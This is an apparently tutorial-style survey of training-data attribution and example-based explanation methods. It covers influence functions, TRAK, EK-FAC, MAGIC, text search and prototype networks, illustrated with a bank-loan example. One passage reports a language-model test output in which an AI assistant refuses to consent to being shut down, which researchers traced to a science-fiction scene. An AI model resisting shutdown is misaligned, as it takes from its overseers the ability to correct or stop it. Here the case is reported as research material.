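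Data values can also guide decisions about which data to buy, collect or discard. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) reports that Data Shapley is becoming a standard tool for assessing data quality, particularly in health care. Ghorbani and Zou used it to value patient records from the UK Biobank, a large medical database, for training models to predict cancer diagnoses. Removing the patients with the lowest values improved the predictions, and adding new patients who resembled those with high values helped more than adding patients at random.

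They also calculated a value for each of the 22 health centres that had supplied the data. For colon cancer, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value. Age was the strongest predictor in the data as a whole, but in Nottingham the patients with and without a diagnosis did not differ significantly in age. The researchers suggest that this explains the negative value. The negative value doesn't mean that the centre's records were wrong, and paying data suppliers by such values would penalise a centre for having unusual patients.

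Influence scores can also show how vulnerable a model is to manipulated data. Koh and Liang used them to make changes to single training images that a person would not notice. They made a separate change for each test image, and altering one of the 1,800 training images reversed the classification of 335 out of 591 test images.

The last main use is tracing an error to its source. Koh and Liang trained a model on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children, three of whom had returned. They removed 20 of the children who had not, so three of the remaining four had returned. The model then misclassified many children in the test data.

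For one of these errors, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The three who had returned to hospital contributed to the error, while the fourth counteracted it. Looking at the model's weights would not have revealed the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the feature that marked a patient as a child.

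## Does sample importance hold up in large neural networks?

Koh and Liang checked their influence estimates on a neural network with only 2,616 parameters. Modern networks have millions or billions, and developers train them in ways that break the assumptions behind the influence formula.

### Which assumptions fail?

The formula describes the effect of removing a training example only if the loss has a single minimum, training has reached it, and the Hessian (the matrix of the loss's second derivatives) is invertible.

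Large networks usually have many equally good parameter settings. For example, suppose the bank predicts its loss on a defaulted loan as the sum of two parameters, a + b. For the four past losses of 1, 2, 3 and 10 thousand, any pair that adds up to 4 is optimal. Every entry of the Hessian is then 1, so it has no inverse.

Software avoids this problem with damping, which adds a small number λ to the diagonal of the Hessian. In this example, the estimated effect of removing the 10 becomes −1.5 × 2/(2 + λ). Stronger damping shrinks the estimate, from almost exactly −1.5 when λ is 0.001 to −1.2 when λ is 0.5.

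Damping makes the calculation possible, but it doesn't give the network a single optimum, so retraining from a new random start can still end at different parameters.

Developers also tend to stop training early, to save computation or to keep the network from memorising its data. Suppose the bank's original model, which predicts a single number, started at 0 and stopped at 3 instead of 4. Removing the record of 1 and training to the end would give 5, a change of +2. But continuing to train on all four records would have produced half of this change.

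### How fragile are the estimates?

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with the results of retraining for networks of increasing size. To save time, they started each retraining from the trained model's parameters instead of random ones, after checking that both starting points gave similar results. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

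They began with a tiny network for classifying iris flowers, for which they could calculate the exact Hessian. The correlation was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

For larger networks, they chose the test image with the highest loss and one with a median loss. They then retrained without each of the 40 training images that had the highest estimated influence. With weight decay, the rank correlations for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10) included:

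| Network, from shallow to deep | Digits, highest loss | Digits, median loss | Photographs, highest loss | Photographs, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (2,600 parameters) | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet (44,000 parameters) | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Accuracy mostly falls with depth, but each number comes from one test image and 40 training images. Weight decay didn't always help. For the photograph with the highest loss, ResNet-18 reached 0.69 without it and 0.42 with it.

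On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. These low correlations may partly reflect noise in the retraining. When Basu and colleagues trained the original network for two more passes through all the data, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68, which is probably much more than removing one photograph would change it.

### What do the estimates measure?

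Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, accepted that the estimates often fail to match retraining and looked for the cause. They divided the difference into five parts:

- Warm start: the formula starts from the trained parameters, but retraining starts from the initial ones.
- Proximity: damping keeps the new parameters close to the old ones.
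- Non-convergence: retraining also improves the fit to the remaining examples.
- Linearisation: the formula extends a slope as a straight line, although the true effect may curve.
- Solver error: software only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian.

Warm start, proximity and non-convergence dominated in the neural networks they tested. These three are differences between two quantities, while linearisation and solver error are mistakes in estimating one of them. Bae and colleagues therefore defined the quantity that influence functions do approximate, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To calculate it for a removed example z, one searches for the parameters θ that minimise

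D(new outputs, old outputs) − (1/n) × L(z, θ) + (λ/2) × ‖θ − θ_old‖².

The term D is the average distance between the new and old predictions on the training data, so it keeps the model's behaviour stable. The middle term rewards a higher loss on z, and the last term penalises movement away from the old parameters. If no example is removed, the old parameters are the best solution, whether or not training had finished.

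For the bank's model that stopped at 3, D is half the squared gap between the new and old predictions. Without damping, the three quantities are:

| Record removed | Change after full retraining | PBRF | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +0.67 | +0.50 |
| 2 | +1.67 | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| 3 | +1.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −1 | −2.33 | −1.75 |

The influence estimate is always three quarters of the PBRF, but it has no fixed ratio to the retraining result. The unfinished model fits the record of 3 exactly, so the PBRF and the estimate are both zero for that record, yet full retraining without it raises the prediction by 1.33.

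Bae and colleagues found the same pattern in five image networks by removing 20 random training examples from each. Influence estimates had a rank correlation of −0.08 to 0.12 with retraining from scratch, and 0.52 to 0.99 with the PBRF. Their retraining results look even worse than those of Basu and colleagues, probably because random examples have smaller effects than the most influential ones.

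They conclude that influence functions are not necessarily fragile, because the estimates are accurate for the PBRF. This is a good defence of the calculation, and the PBRF can help a developer find mislabelled records. But an applicant who asks whether the bank would have approved her without a certain past borrower in its data is asking what a retrained model would decide, and the PBRF doesn't show that.

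Other researchers have adopted the new standard. For example, *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) compares estimates for whole groups of examples with the PBRF instead of with the results of retraining. A claim that an influence method is "accurate" may therefore mean that it matches either the PBRF or the results of retraining.

### The linear datamodeling score

The effect of one example can be too small to measure reliably, so researchers now often test how well the scores predict larger changes. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which works as follows:

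1. Draw random subsets of the training data, each containing half of it, for example.
2. For one test case, predict the model's output on each subset by adding up the importance scores of the examples in it.
3. Train a model on each subset and record its actual output.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, then average over many test cases.

Suppose the bank scores its four records by their leave-one-out effects on the prediction, which are −1, −0.67, −0.33 and +2. The scores for the subset {1, 2} sum to −1.67, and a model trained on it predicts 1.5. The scores for {3, 10} sum to +1.67, and its model predicts 6.5. The sums rank all six pairs of records in the same order as the models' predictions, so the LDS is 1, even though the sums are far from the predictions themselves.

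A high LDS shows that the scores predict the effect of changing many examples together, which is weaker evidence about any single example. The test also requires a lot of compute. Park and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 subsets to average out randomness, or 500 models per dataset, which would be infeasible for the largest language models. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) adds that random variation in training affects such tests, so a better match with retrained models does not guarantee that a method finds the relevant training examples.

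### TRAK

Park and colleagues designed TRAK to approach the accuracy of datamodels at a much lower cost. It turns a neural network into a simpler model for which a good leave-one-out formula already exists:

1. Approximate the network near its trained parameters by a linear model. The gradient of the network's output on an example becomes that example's list of features.
2. Shorten each gradient by multiplying it by a random table. A gradient with millions of entries might become a list of 4,000 numbers, and products between gradients stay roughly the same.
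3. Apply the leave-one-out formula for logistic regression to the short lists.
4. Repeat this for several networks trained on random subsets, and average the results.
5. Set small scores to zero, much as datamodels do.

In step 3, let φ(x) be the short list for the new case and Φ the table of short lists for all training examples. The scores are then

φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ Q,

where Q multiplies each example's score by 1 minus the probability that the network gives to its correct class. An example that the network already classifies with near certainty therefore gets a score close to zero.

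Park and colleagues report that TRAK matched the accuracy of datamodels with, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation. On CIFAR-10, its linear datamodeling score (LDS) was 0.355 with 100 separately trained networks and 0.329 with 100 checkpoints from five training runs. These results are useful given how little computation they took, but the correlations are too modest for an auditor to rely on them to establish the effect of one image.

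*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses the sources of error in TRAK. The leave-one-out formula adds almost no error. The linear approximation adds substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from unimportant ones, though compressing the gradients too much can destroy that separation. The proofs cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes many deep networks.

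### EK-FAC and language models

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They needed only one trained model, but they had to handle the Hessian with less computation. They replaced it with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, a related matrix that never has negative curvature, so adding damping always makes it invertible.

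This table is still enormous. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so the table for that layer alone has a trillion entries. The researchers used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which treats the layers as independent and describes each layer with two smaller tables, each with a million entries in this example. One records how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the gradients at its outputs.

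The two small tables define a million directions in which the layer's weights can move. EK-FAC then corrects the approximation by measuring the curvature along each direction. This happens once per model, whereas older iterative methods need up to thousands of steps for every new output, and each step takes at least as much computation as calculating a gradient.

EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as the standard iterative method did, and better than a plain product of gradients did. The largest model in this comparison had 810 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues did not compare the estimates with retraining, which would have taken too much compute, and they state that they don't know how well the PBRF captures the training effects they care about.

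The second difficulty is calculating a gradient for every training text, which would take as much computation as training the model. One solution is to select 10,000 texts that share words with the output, but this misses texts related only in meaning. The researchers therefore also compressed the gradients of many outputs, so that they could use a single pass through at least 10 million texts for all of them.

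#### What did the scores show?

Influence was concentrated but still spread across many texts. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of texts accounted for 12–52% of the positive influence, depending on the output. An influence score of 1 would mean that adding one more copy of a text multiplies the probability of the output by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1, equivalent to an 11% increase, were rare, and no text scored above 1 for any of the eight outputs plotted. The researchers infer that these outputs came from many texts rather than a few memorised ones.

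The type of influential text changed with the size of the model. In one test output, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top texts shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the output but had little to do with its subject. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top text was a science fiction scene in which a computer pleads with its crew to stay.

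Influence also depended on word order. A text had a significant effect only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. For a question about the first US president, a text that names Washington before mentioning the presidency would presumably have little influence.

These examples are plausible but hard to verify. Grosse and colleagues set aside highly ranked texts whose influence came from only a few tokens because these texts often looked irrelevant, though they don't know whether the rankings were errors. They also searched only part of the training data, studied the models before fine-tuning and left out the attention layers. Leaving out these layers can reduce accuracy. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports an accuracy score of 0.61 for EK-FAC with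 attention layers and 0.52 without them in a test on a very small language model.

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They attribute this to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and the definition of influence itself, since a change in parameters need not lead to a matching change in behaviour. This is compatible with the earlier results, because an estimate can match the PBRF and still be a poor guide to the model's behaviour.

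### Scores from the actual training run

Some newer methods follow the training process instead of estimating its effects from the finished model. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) treats each training step as a separate game. The players are the examples used in that step, and the value divided among them is the reduction in loss on a validation example (one held back for testing). An example's total score is the sum of its Shapley values over all steps.

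With a linear approximation, the contributions within a step add up, so each Shapley value comes from multiplying two gradients. The scores are therefore very similar to TracIn's. The fastest version adds almost no time to training. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) adapts the method to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales the step for each parameter. The paper replaces the raw gradient with the actual update.

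The drawback is that developers must have the validation data before training begins, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) notes. The method suits developers who want to know which data improve results on a planned test, but they can't use it to explain an unexpected answer the model gives a year later.

*MAGIC* (2025) estimates the effect of removing data much more accurately. It works backwards through every step of training to calculate how the final output would change if each example counted slightly more, so it doesn't need to assume a single optimum or finished training. Its LDS was close to 1.0 when 1% of the data was removed, while other methods often scored below 0.4. Its predictions were worse when 20% was removed, because MAGIC extends the effect in a straight line while the true effect curves.

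This accuracy applies to a particular training run. *Small edits, large models* (2026) used MAGIC to score a small set of documents in fine-tuning. It repeated the process with five random orders because pilot work had suggested that scores from one order can contain hidden noise. MAGIC also needs saved checkpoints from training and a separate backward calculation for every output. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to recover the scores for many outputs at once.

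### Can a text search do better?

A simple way to look for the source of a language model's answer is to search the training data for similar text. BM25, a standard search formula, does this without using the model. It ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight.

BM25 often beats influence methods at finding documents that contain a fact. *DATE-LM* (2025) includes a test with 6,708 training examples, in which each question has 10 supporting examples. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, BM25 placed 86% of the supporting examples in its top 50. EK-FAC placed 9% in its top 50, and the best gradient method placed 17%. Random selection would find less than 1%.

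Park and colleagues saw a similar gap when they used TRAK to trace facts, but they then retrained the model without the top-ranked texts. Accuracy on the facts fell by 34% without the texts chosen by TRAK, by 10% without those chosen by BM25, and by only 12% without any of the texts labelled as stating the facts.

The model could evidently learn many of the facts without a text that states them. Park and colleagues suggest that it may combine several texts, or pick up a pattern from sentences about something else, as when "a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" helps a model learn that a person from Korea is Korean. Search is therefore better for finding evidence that an answer is true, but an influence method may be better for finding what caused the model to give that answer.

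Newer comparisons don't all favour search. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports better results than BM25 and a gradient method for explaining whole sentences that a model wrote. *DataDignity* (2026) trains models on invented encyclopedia articles, so researchers know which documents supplied the facts. But knowing the source of a fact doesn't show how the model would have answered without a particular document.

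Gradient methods can now cover very large datasets too. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) introduced TrackStar, which compares compressed gradients. For a model with 8 billion parameters, TrackStar scored all 365 million training passages without first filtering them by shared words. At that scale, however, nobody can check the scores by repeatedly retraining the model.

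#### What does a text match show?

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that traces a language model's output back to trillions of training tokens. According to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), the tool looks for the longest passages that appear word for word in the training data, then ranks the matching documents with BM25. An index makes the search fast even in a huge collection.

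A match shows that the model's output overlaps with its training data, but not that the matching document influenced the output. If a bank's chatbot writes "late payments can lower your credit score", the same words may appear on thousands of web pages, and removing any one of them from the training data would probably not change the output. Conversely, a search for exact matches would probably miss the science fiction scene that ranked first for the shutdown refusal, because the two share few words.

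Exact matching also fails if the model changes the wording. The same paper on code found that OLMoTrace had trouble tracing longer pieces of code with renamed variables, because each new name breaks the match. The experiments were preliminary and the paper is about a competing approach, but the weakness follows from how the tool works. A text match is still good evidence of copying and a useful starting point for checking a claim.

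### When are the scores accurate enough?

For a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, influence functions are accurate enough to estimate the effect of removing a given record. Bae and colleagues found that all five sources of difference were small for such models. A bank using this kind of credit model could therefore tell the applicant roughly how much one past borrower affected her rating.

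For deep networks, sample importance scores are good enough to decide which records a person should check first. A wrong score then wastes a few minutes, and the person makes the final decision. A bank that needs to know the effect of one disputed record should train its network several times with the record and several times without it, then compare the averages. If the effect is smaller than the variation between runs, the bank can't attribute a particular rating to that record.

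MAGIC supports more precise claims about small changes to the data if the developer can reproduce the training run. For large pretrained language models, influence scores can suggest what kinds of text contribute to a behaviour, and developers can test this by changing a smaller model's training data. The scores are not accurate enough to divide payment or blame among individual documents.

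## How do hybrid methods such as case-based reasoning work?

A hybrid method explains an output by showing relevant examples together with the features that make them relevant. Many hybrid methods come from case-based reasoning, in which a system solves a new problem by looking up similar old ones. For example, a bank could compare each loan applicant with past borrowers.

### The case-based reasoning cycle

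Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, described the process as a cycle of four steps. For a loan, they would be:

1. **Retrieve:** The system finds past borrowers who are similar to the applicant.
2. **Reuse:** It takes their outcomes as a proposed answer and adapts it if necessary. If the closest match defaulted on a slightly larger debt, the system might predict a slightly lower risk for the applicant.
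3. **Revise:** Someone tests the proposed answer and corrects it. According to *Towards case-based medical learning in radiological decision making using content-based image retrieval*, the test can be a trial in the real world or an evaluation by a teacher.
4. **Retain:** The system stores the applicant's file and the confirmed answer as a new case.

A case-based reasoning system learns by adding cases instead of adjusting parameters. The revise step is difficult in lending, because a bank that rejects an applicant never finds out whether she would have repaid, so its stored cases will mostly be people it accepted.

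Case-based reasoning can make predictions on its own, but most of the methods below use only its retrieve step, to explain a separate model's output.

### What makes a method a hybrid?

A simple test is whether the explanation gives both the examples and the features that link them to the input.

Plain nearest-neighbour retrieval fails this test. It adds up the differences between the applicant and each past borrower, then shows the borrower with the smallest total. The applicant sees someone with a low income and a large debt, but has to guess which of the two mattered to the model. Retrieval passes if it weights each feature by its importance to the model and shows the applicant the weights. If it hides the weights, it may choose better examples, but the applicant still has to guess which features mattered.

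Gates and Leake make a similar distinction in *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*. They sort 16 projects by the knowledge each explanation presents, such as the retrieved case alone, the key features behind its retrieval or how the system measured similarity. The boundaries are not sharp. For example, they classify a system for hospital admissions as showing the case alone, although its text also highlighted features that supported or undermined the comparison, which makes the system a hybrid under the test above.

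### Weighted retrieval

The two-feature loan model shows how weights can change which example a user sees. As before, each feature runs from 0 for a typical applicant to 1 for this applicant's own value, so she has a 1 for both. Past borrower A has 0.5 for income and 0.9 for debt, and past borrower B has 0.9 and 0.6. The Shapley values calculated earlier, 0.25 for income and 0.45 for debt, serve as weights:

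distance = 0.25 × (difference in income) + 0.45 × (difference in debt).

| Past borrower | Difference in income | Difference in debt | Unweighted distance | Weighted distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.170 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.205 |

B is the closest match without weights, but A is closest with them, because his debt is almost the same as hers and the model relies more on debt. The bank could show her A's file with the two weights and point out that debt is the main reason for the match.

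Which example is chosen depends on how the analyst calculated the weights. A is closer only if the weight on debt is more than 4/3 of the weight on income. In the earlier example of a model that ignores income, marginal replacement gave income a score of 0 and debt 0.15, which would make A the closest match. Conditional replacement gave both features 0.075, which would make B the closest. The user may not notice how much the match depends on the method used to calculate the weights, because a real person's file looks like solid evidence.

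### Twin systems

*How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) uses the term "twin system" for a neural network paired with a case-based reasoner. The two run as separate modules on the same dataset. The network makes the predictions, and the reasoner explains them with similar cases, using feature weights that describe what the network has learned.

Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 search results and read 90 papers in full. Only 34 of those papers described true twin systems, 21 different ones in all. In most of the other papers, the network supplied features or weights to a case-based reasoner that made the predictions itself.

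The main technical question is how to calculate the weights. Around 1999, Shin and colleagues compared four methods. One of the two that performed best, called sensitivity, sets a feature to zero, records how far the prediction changes and averages the result over all training examples. The resulting weights are global, meaning they are the same for every applicant, so they can mislead if the model relies on debt for some applicants and on job history for others.

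In the mid-2000s, Nugent and Cunningham introduced local weights for twin systems. They fitted a linear model around the case, much as LIME did about ten years later, and used the model's coefficients as retrieval weights.

It isn't clear that local weights are better than global ones. The Korean group found that local weights performed markedly better, but its local method trained a network to produce weights instead of predictions, so the method could not explain an existing model. In a later comparison by Kenny and Keane, local weights from LIME were not appreciably better than popular global weights, including sensitivity.

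One could test a twin system by checking how often the retrieved cases have the outcome the network predicts, but this is weak evidence of faithfulness. If A and B both defaulted, either one matches a prediction of default, even though one is closer by the weighted distance and the other by the unweighted distance.

The retrieved cases in a twin system resemble the input, but they don't show what caused the output. In an example from Keane and Kenny, a network classifies a handwritten 6 as a 0. The closest training images also look like 6s but are labelled "0", and Keane and Kenny conclude that this resemblance caused the mistake. The explanation is plausible, but to confirm it a developer would need to correct those labels, retrain the network and see whether the error disappears.

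### LEAFAGE

*LEAFAGE*, which explained house prices in an earlier example, calculates local weights from the part of the model's decision boundary closest to the case. For a house that the model classifies as "high value", it works as follows:

1. Find the most similar house in the training data that the model classifies as "low value". This house probably lies close to the boundary between the two classes.
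2. Collect the training examples closest to that house, with equal numbers from each class. In the tests, each class had ten times as many examples as there were features, so five features would require 50 houses of each class.
3. Fit a linear model that separates the two groups. Its weights, w, show which features matter near the boundary.
4. Rank the training examples by their dissimilarity to the case.

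For a training example t and a case z, the dissimilarity is

|w·t − w·z| × distance(t, z).

The first factor measures how differently the linear model scores the two houses. The ordinary distance keeps the chosen examples close to the case, because the linear model's weights may be wrong further away. LEAFAGE counts as a hybrid because the user sees both the houses and the feature scores.

The formula lets differences in two features cancel out. Suppose the weights are 0.25 for income and 0.45 for debt, and a past borrower has 1.45 for income and 0.75 for debt. His lower income adds 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.1125 to the linear model's score, and his smaller debt subtracts 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.1125. His dissimilarity to the applicant is therefore zero, and LEAFAGE would rank him above someone who differs from her only slightly. The linear model gives him and the applicant the same score, but she might not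 see why he is her closest match.

The researchers tested the weights in 36 combinations of datasets and models. They measured how well the local linear model reproduced the real model's decisions on nearby cases, with 50% being the score expected by chance. LIME did significantly better in 11 of the 18 combinations with linear models, and LEAFAGE did better in 5 of the 18 with non-linear models. The paper's claim that LEAFAGE performs better overall than the state of the art is therefore too strong. On the hardest dataset, LEAFAGE scored 65% for a decision tree, compared with 59.5% for LIME. A score that low means the weights are a poor guide to which examples the model treats as similar.

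LEAFAGE takes its examples from the training data, but it selects them by resemblance and not by influence.

### SimplEx and ProtoDash

In 1999, Caruana and colleagues found similar patients by comparing the internal representations of a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. These representations are lists of numbers that the network calculates before its output. The method showed which patients the network represented similarly, but not which features made them similar.

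Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, introduced SimplEx, which provides both. The user chooses a set of reference examples, called the corpus. SimplEx then searches for a mixture of these examples whose representation is as close as possible to that of the new case. It minimises

‖h − (w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …)‖,

where each weight is between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to 1. Suppose each representation has only two numbers, and the applicant's is (0.5, 0.3):

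| Past borrower | Representation | Model's score | Weight in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | −1 | 0.2 |
| Mixture | (0.5, 0.3) | 1.1 | 1 |

The mixture matches her representation exactly. SimplEx requires the network's last step to be linear, so the same weights also reproduce her score: 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.1. (For a classifier, this is the score before the network converts it into a probability.)

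If her representation were (0.8, 0.6), no mixture of these three borrowers would match it. The closest mixture would be (0.6, 0.4), at a distance of 0.28. This distance is called the corpus residual, and when it is above zero, the user knows that the chosen examples don't fully explain the case.

SimplEx then scores the features of each corpus example with a version of Integrated Gradients that measures how much each feature shifts the representation instead of the output. The shift from feature i of example c is

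(xᵢᶜ − xᵢ⁰) × ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂xᵢ dt,

where x⁰ is the baseline, g is the part of the network that produces the representation and the integral follows the straight line from the baseline to the example. SimplEx keeps only the part of this shift that points from the baseline's representation towards the new case's, and multiplies it by the example's weight in the mixture. If the mixture is exact, the scores of all features of all examples add up to 1. A score of 0.35 for borrower 1's debt would mean that his debt accounts for 35% of the movement from the baseline to the applicant's representation.

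This meets the criterion for a hybrid method, although the scores describe the past borrowers' features. The applicant still has to compare the values of those features with her own.

#### How accurate are the mixtures?

Crabbé and colleagues tested SimplEx on a model of prostate cancer mortality, with a corpus of 100 patients, and on handwritten digits, with a corpus of 1,000 images. In both cases, about five examples were enough to closely match the new case's representation and output. Averaging the nearest neighbours was less accurate, particularly when too many were included.

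They also tested the feature scores by blacking out the highest-scoring pixels in the corpus images and measuring how much worse the match became. When they blacked out only a few pixels, the ones chosen by SimplEx's scores worsened the match more than the ones chosen by ordinary Integrated Gradients. With more pixels blacked out, the two methods performed about equally.

Even when one mixture of examples fits closely, other mixtures sometimes fit equally well, so two users could see different past borrowers as the explanation for the same prediction.

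The explanation also depends on the choice of corpus. Crabbé and colleagues trained a model on American patients and used it to predict outcomes for British ones. When the corpus was American, the model's wrong prediction for one British patient looked reliable, because the model had classified all the similar patients correctly. When the corpus was British, the most relevant patient was one the model had misclassified, which would have given a doctor reason to doubt the prediction.

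This example also shows that SimplEx measures resemblance, not influence on the model. The British patients were not in the training data, so they can't have influenced the model, but their outcomes are still useful for judging whether it works on people like them.

#### ProtoDash

ProtoDash, a method for summarising datasets, selects a few records and weights them so that together they resemble a target group, or a single applicant, as closely as possible. The weights apply to whole records rather than individual features, so ProtoDash alone is not a hybrid method. It becomes one if the software adds a score for how closely each feature of a selected record matches the applicant's. ProtoDash can work from the data alone, so its examples and these feature scores need not reflect how the model makes decisions.

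### Prototype networks

A prototype network compares the input with stored examples as part of calculating its prediction. In all the methods described so far, the model makes its prediction without using the examples that appear in the explanation.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, and used it to identify 200 species of birds. The network divides a photograph into a 7 by 7 grid and represents each cell by a list of numbers. It also stores ten prototypes for each species, such as a typical head or wing. A prediction takes three steps:

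1. Compare each prototype with every cell of the grid.
2. Keep the highest similarity score for each prototype.
3. Multiply these scores by weights and add them up to get a total for each species.

The similarity between a cell and a prototype is

log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)],

where d is the distance between their representations and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.6 and a squared distance of 1 scores only 0.7. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.5 against a prototype of that species' head, and the wing scored 4.4 against a prototype of its wing.

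Each prototype begins as an arbitrary list of numbers that matches no real image. Training adjusts the network so that each photograph contains something close to a prototype of its own species, and nothing close to prototypes of other species. The software then replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so that people can see what it represents. The researchers prove that if the prototypes don't move far, this replacement doesn't change a confident, correct prediction. Finally, training adjusts the weights in step 3 so that the network relies less on reasoning such as "this is species X because it doesn't look like species Y".

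"This Looks Like That" compares ProtoPNet, built on six existing networks, with the same networks without prototypes. Adding prototypes changed accuracy by between −3.5 and +2.9 percentage points. On photographs cropped to show only the bird, three ProtoPNets combined reached 84.8% accuracy, close to some of the best models at the time.

ProtoPNet's explanation shows a patch from a training photograph and marks the matching region of the new one, so it counts as a hybrid. The network also uses this comparison to make its prediction, so a lower similarity to the woodpecker's head would directly reduce the score for that species. However, the similarity doesn't measure how much the training photograph influenced the prediction. If the developers removed that photograph and retrained the network, a similar patch from another photograph might replace it and the prediction might stay the same.

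### Does the model's similarity match what people see?

A network can match two bird heads without comparing the visible features, such as colour or beak shape, that a user would probably assume it used. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) describes two experiments designed to show this.

In one experiment, ProtoPNet correctly matched a prototype of a bird's head to the head in a photograph. Researchers then changed small areas of the photograph too slightly for a person to notice. ProtoPNet now matched the same prototype to the bird's stomach, with an even higher score, and still identified the species correctly. The researchers calculated the changes to cause this error, so the result shows that such mismatches are possible but not that they are common.

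The other experiment is closer to ordinary use. The researchers heavily compressed the training photographs of half the species, as might happen if a dataset combined images from different sources. They then tested the network on compressed and original versions of the same photographs. The similarity scores dropped sharply for the originals, although the two versions looked almost the same to a person. The network had learned to use traces of the compression, but its explanations showed only patches of birds.

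ProtoPNet's explanation is faithful in one sense, because the displayed scores are the ones the network uses. But the pictures don't show what the scores measure. In medical imaging, a doctor could therefore believe that the network had recognised a tumour when it had recognised the type of scanner.

*HIVE* (2021) compared the networks' similarity scores with people's ratings. The two were almost uncorrelated (0.06) for ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. The study also found no significant relationship for ProtoPNet, but this evidence is weaker because the reported figures imply only about ten data points. Together with the compression experiment, these results give good reason to doubt that people can judge these matches by eye.

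#### Attempts to close the gap

One response is to make the network less sensitive to changes that people can't see. Hoffmann and colleagues found that adding altered images to the training data made ProtoPNet more robust but less accurate.

Another approach is to explain each match in more detail. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, score how much an image's colour hue, shape, texture, contrast and saturation contribute to a match. The user can then see, for example, that two bird heads match mainly because of their texture. But the network's real reason might not be among these five properties. It could be traces of compression, for instance.

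*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype networks that compare parts of images, still lists the meaning of similarity scores as an open problem. It suggests training separate prototypes for colour, shape and texture. It also warns against having another AI model describe a prototype, for example as "a bird's head with orange and blue coloring". The description would show what the second model recognises in the image, which might not be what the prototype network used.

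More recently, *Engram Memory Network* (2026) selects prototypes that look more like the particular input, instead of generic examples of its class. Across five datasets, its prototypes were on average 17% closer to the input than those of the best competing method, according to two automatic measures of visual similarity designed to approximate human judgement. The researchers also trained models with broad labels such as "tree" and checked whether the prototypes matched the input's hidden subclass, such as "pine" or "oak". The new method again did substantially better.

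These results suggest that the prototypes will look more convincing, but the researchers didn't ask people to judge them. Even if a prototype looks very much like the input, the network may have matched them for a different reason.

### Feature scores inside training examples

Another type of hybrid starts with the training examples that influenced a prediction and scores the features within them. A linear credit model with one weight for income and one for debt shows how this can work. TracIn scores a training example by multiplying two gradients. If training minimises half the squared error, the product for this model is

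e × e′ × (income × income′ + debt × debt′),

where e and e′ are the model's errors on the past borrower and the applicant. For past borrower A, the part in brackets is 0.5 × 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. Debt supplies 0.9 of this, so it accounts for 64% of his influence.

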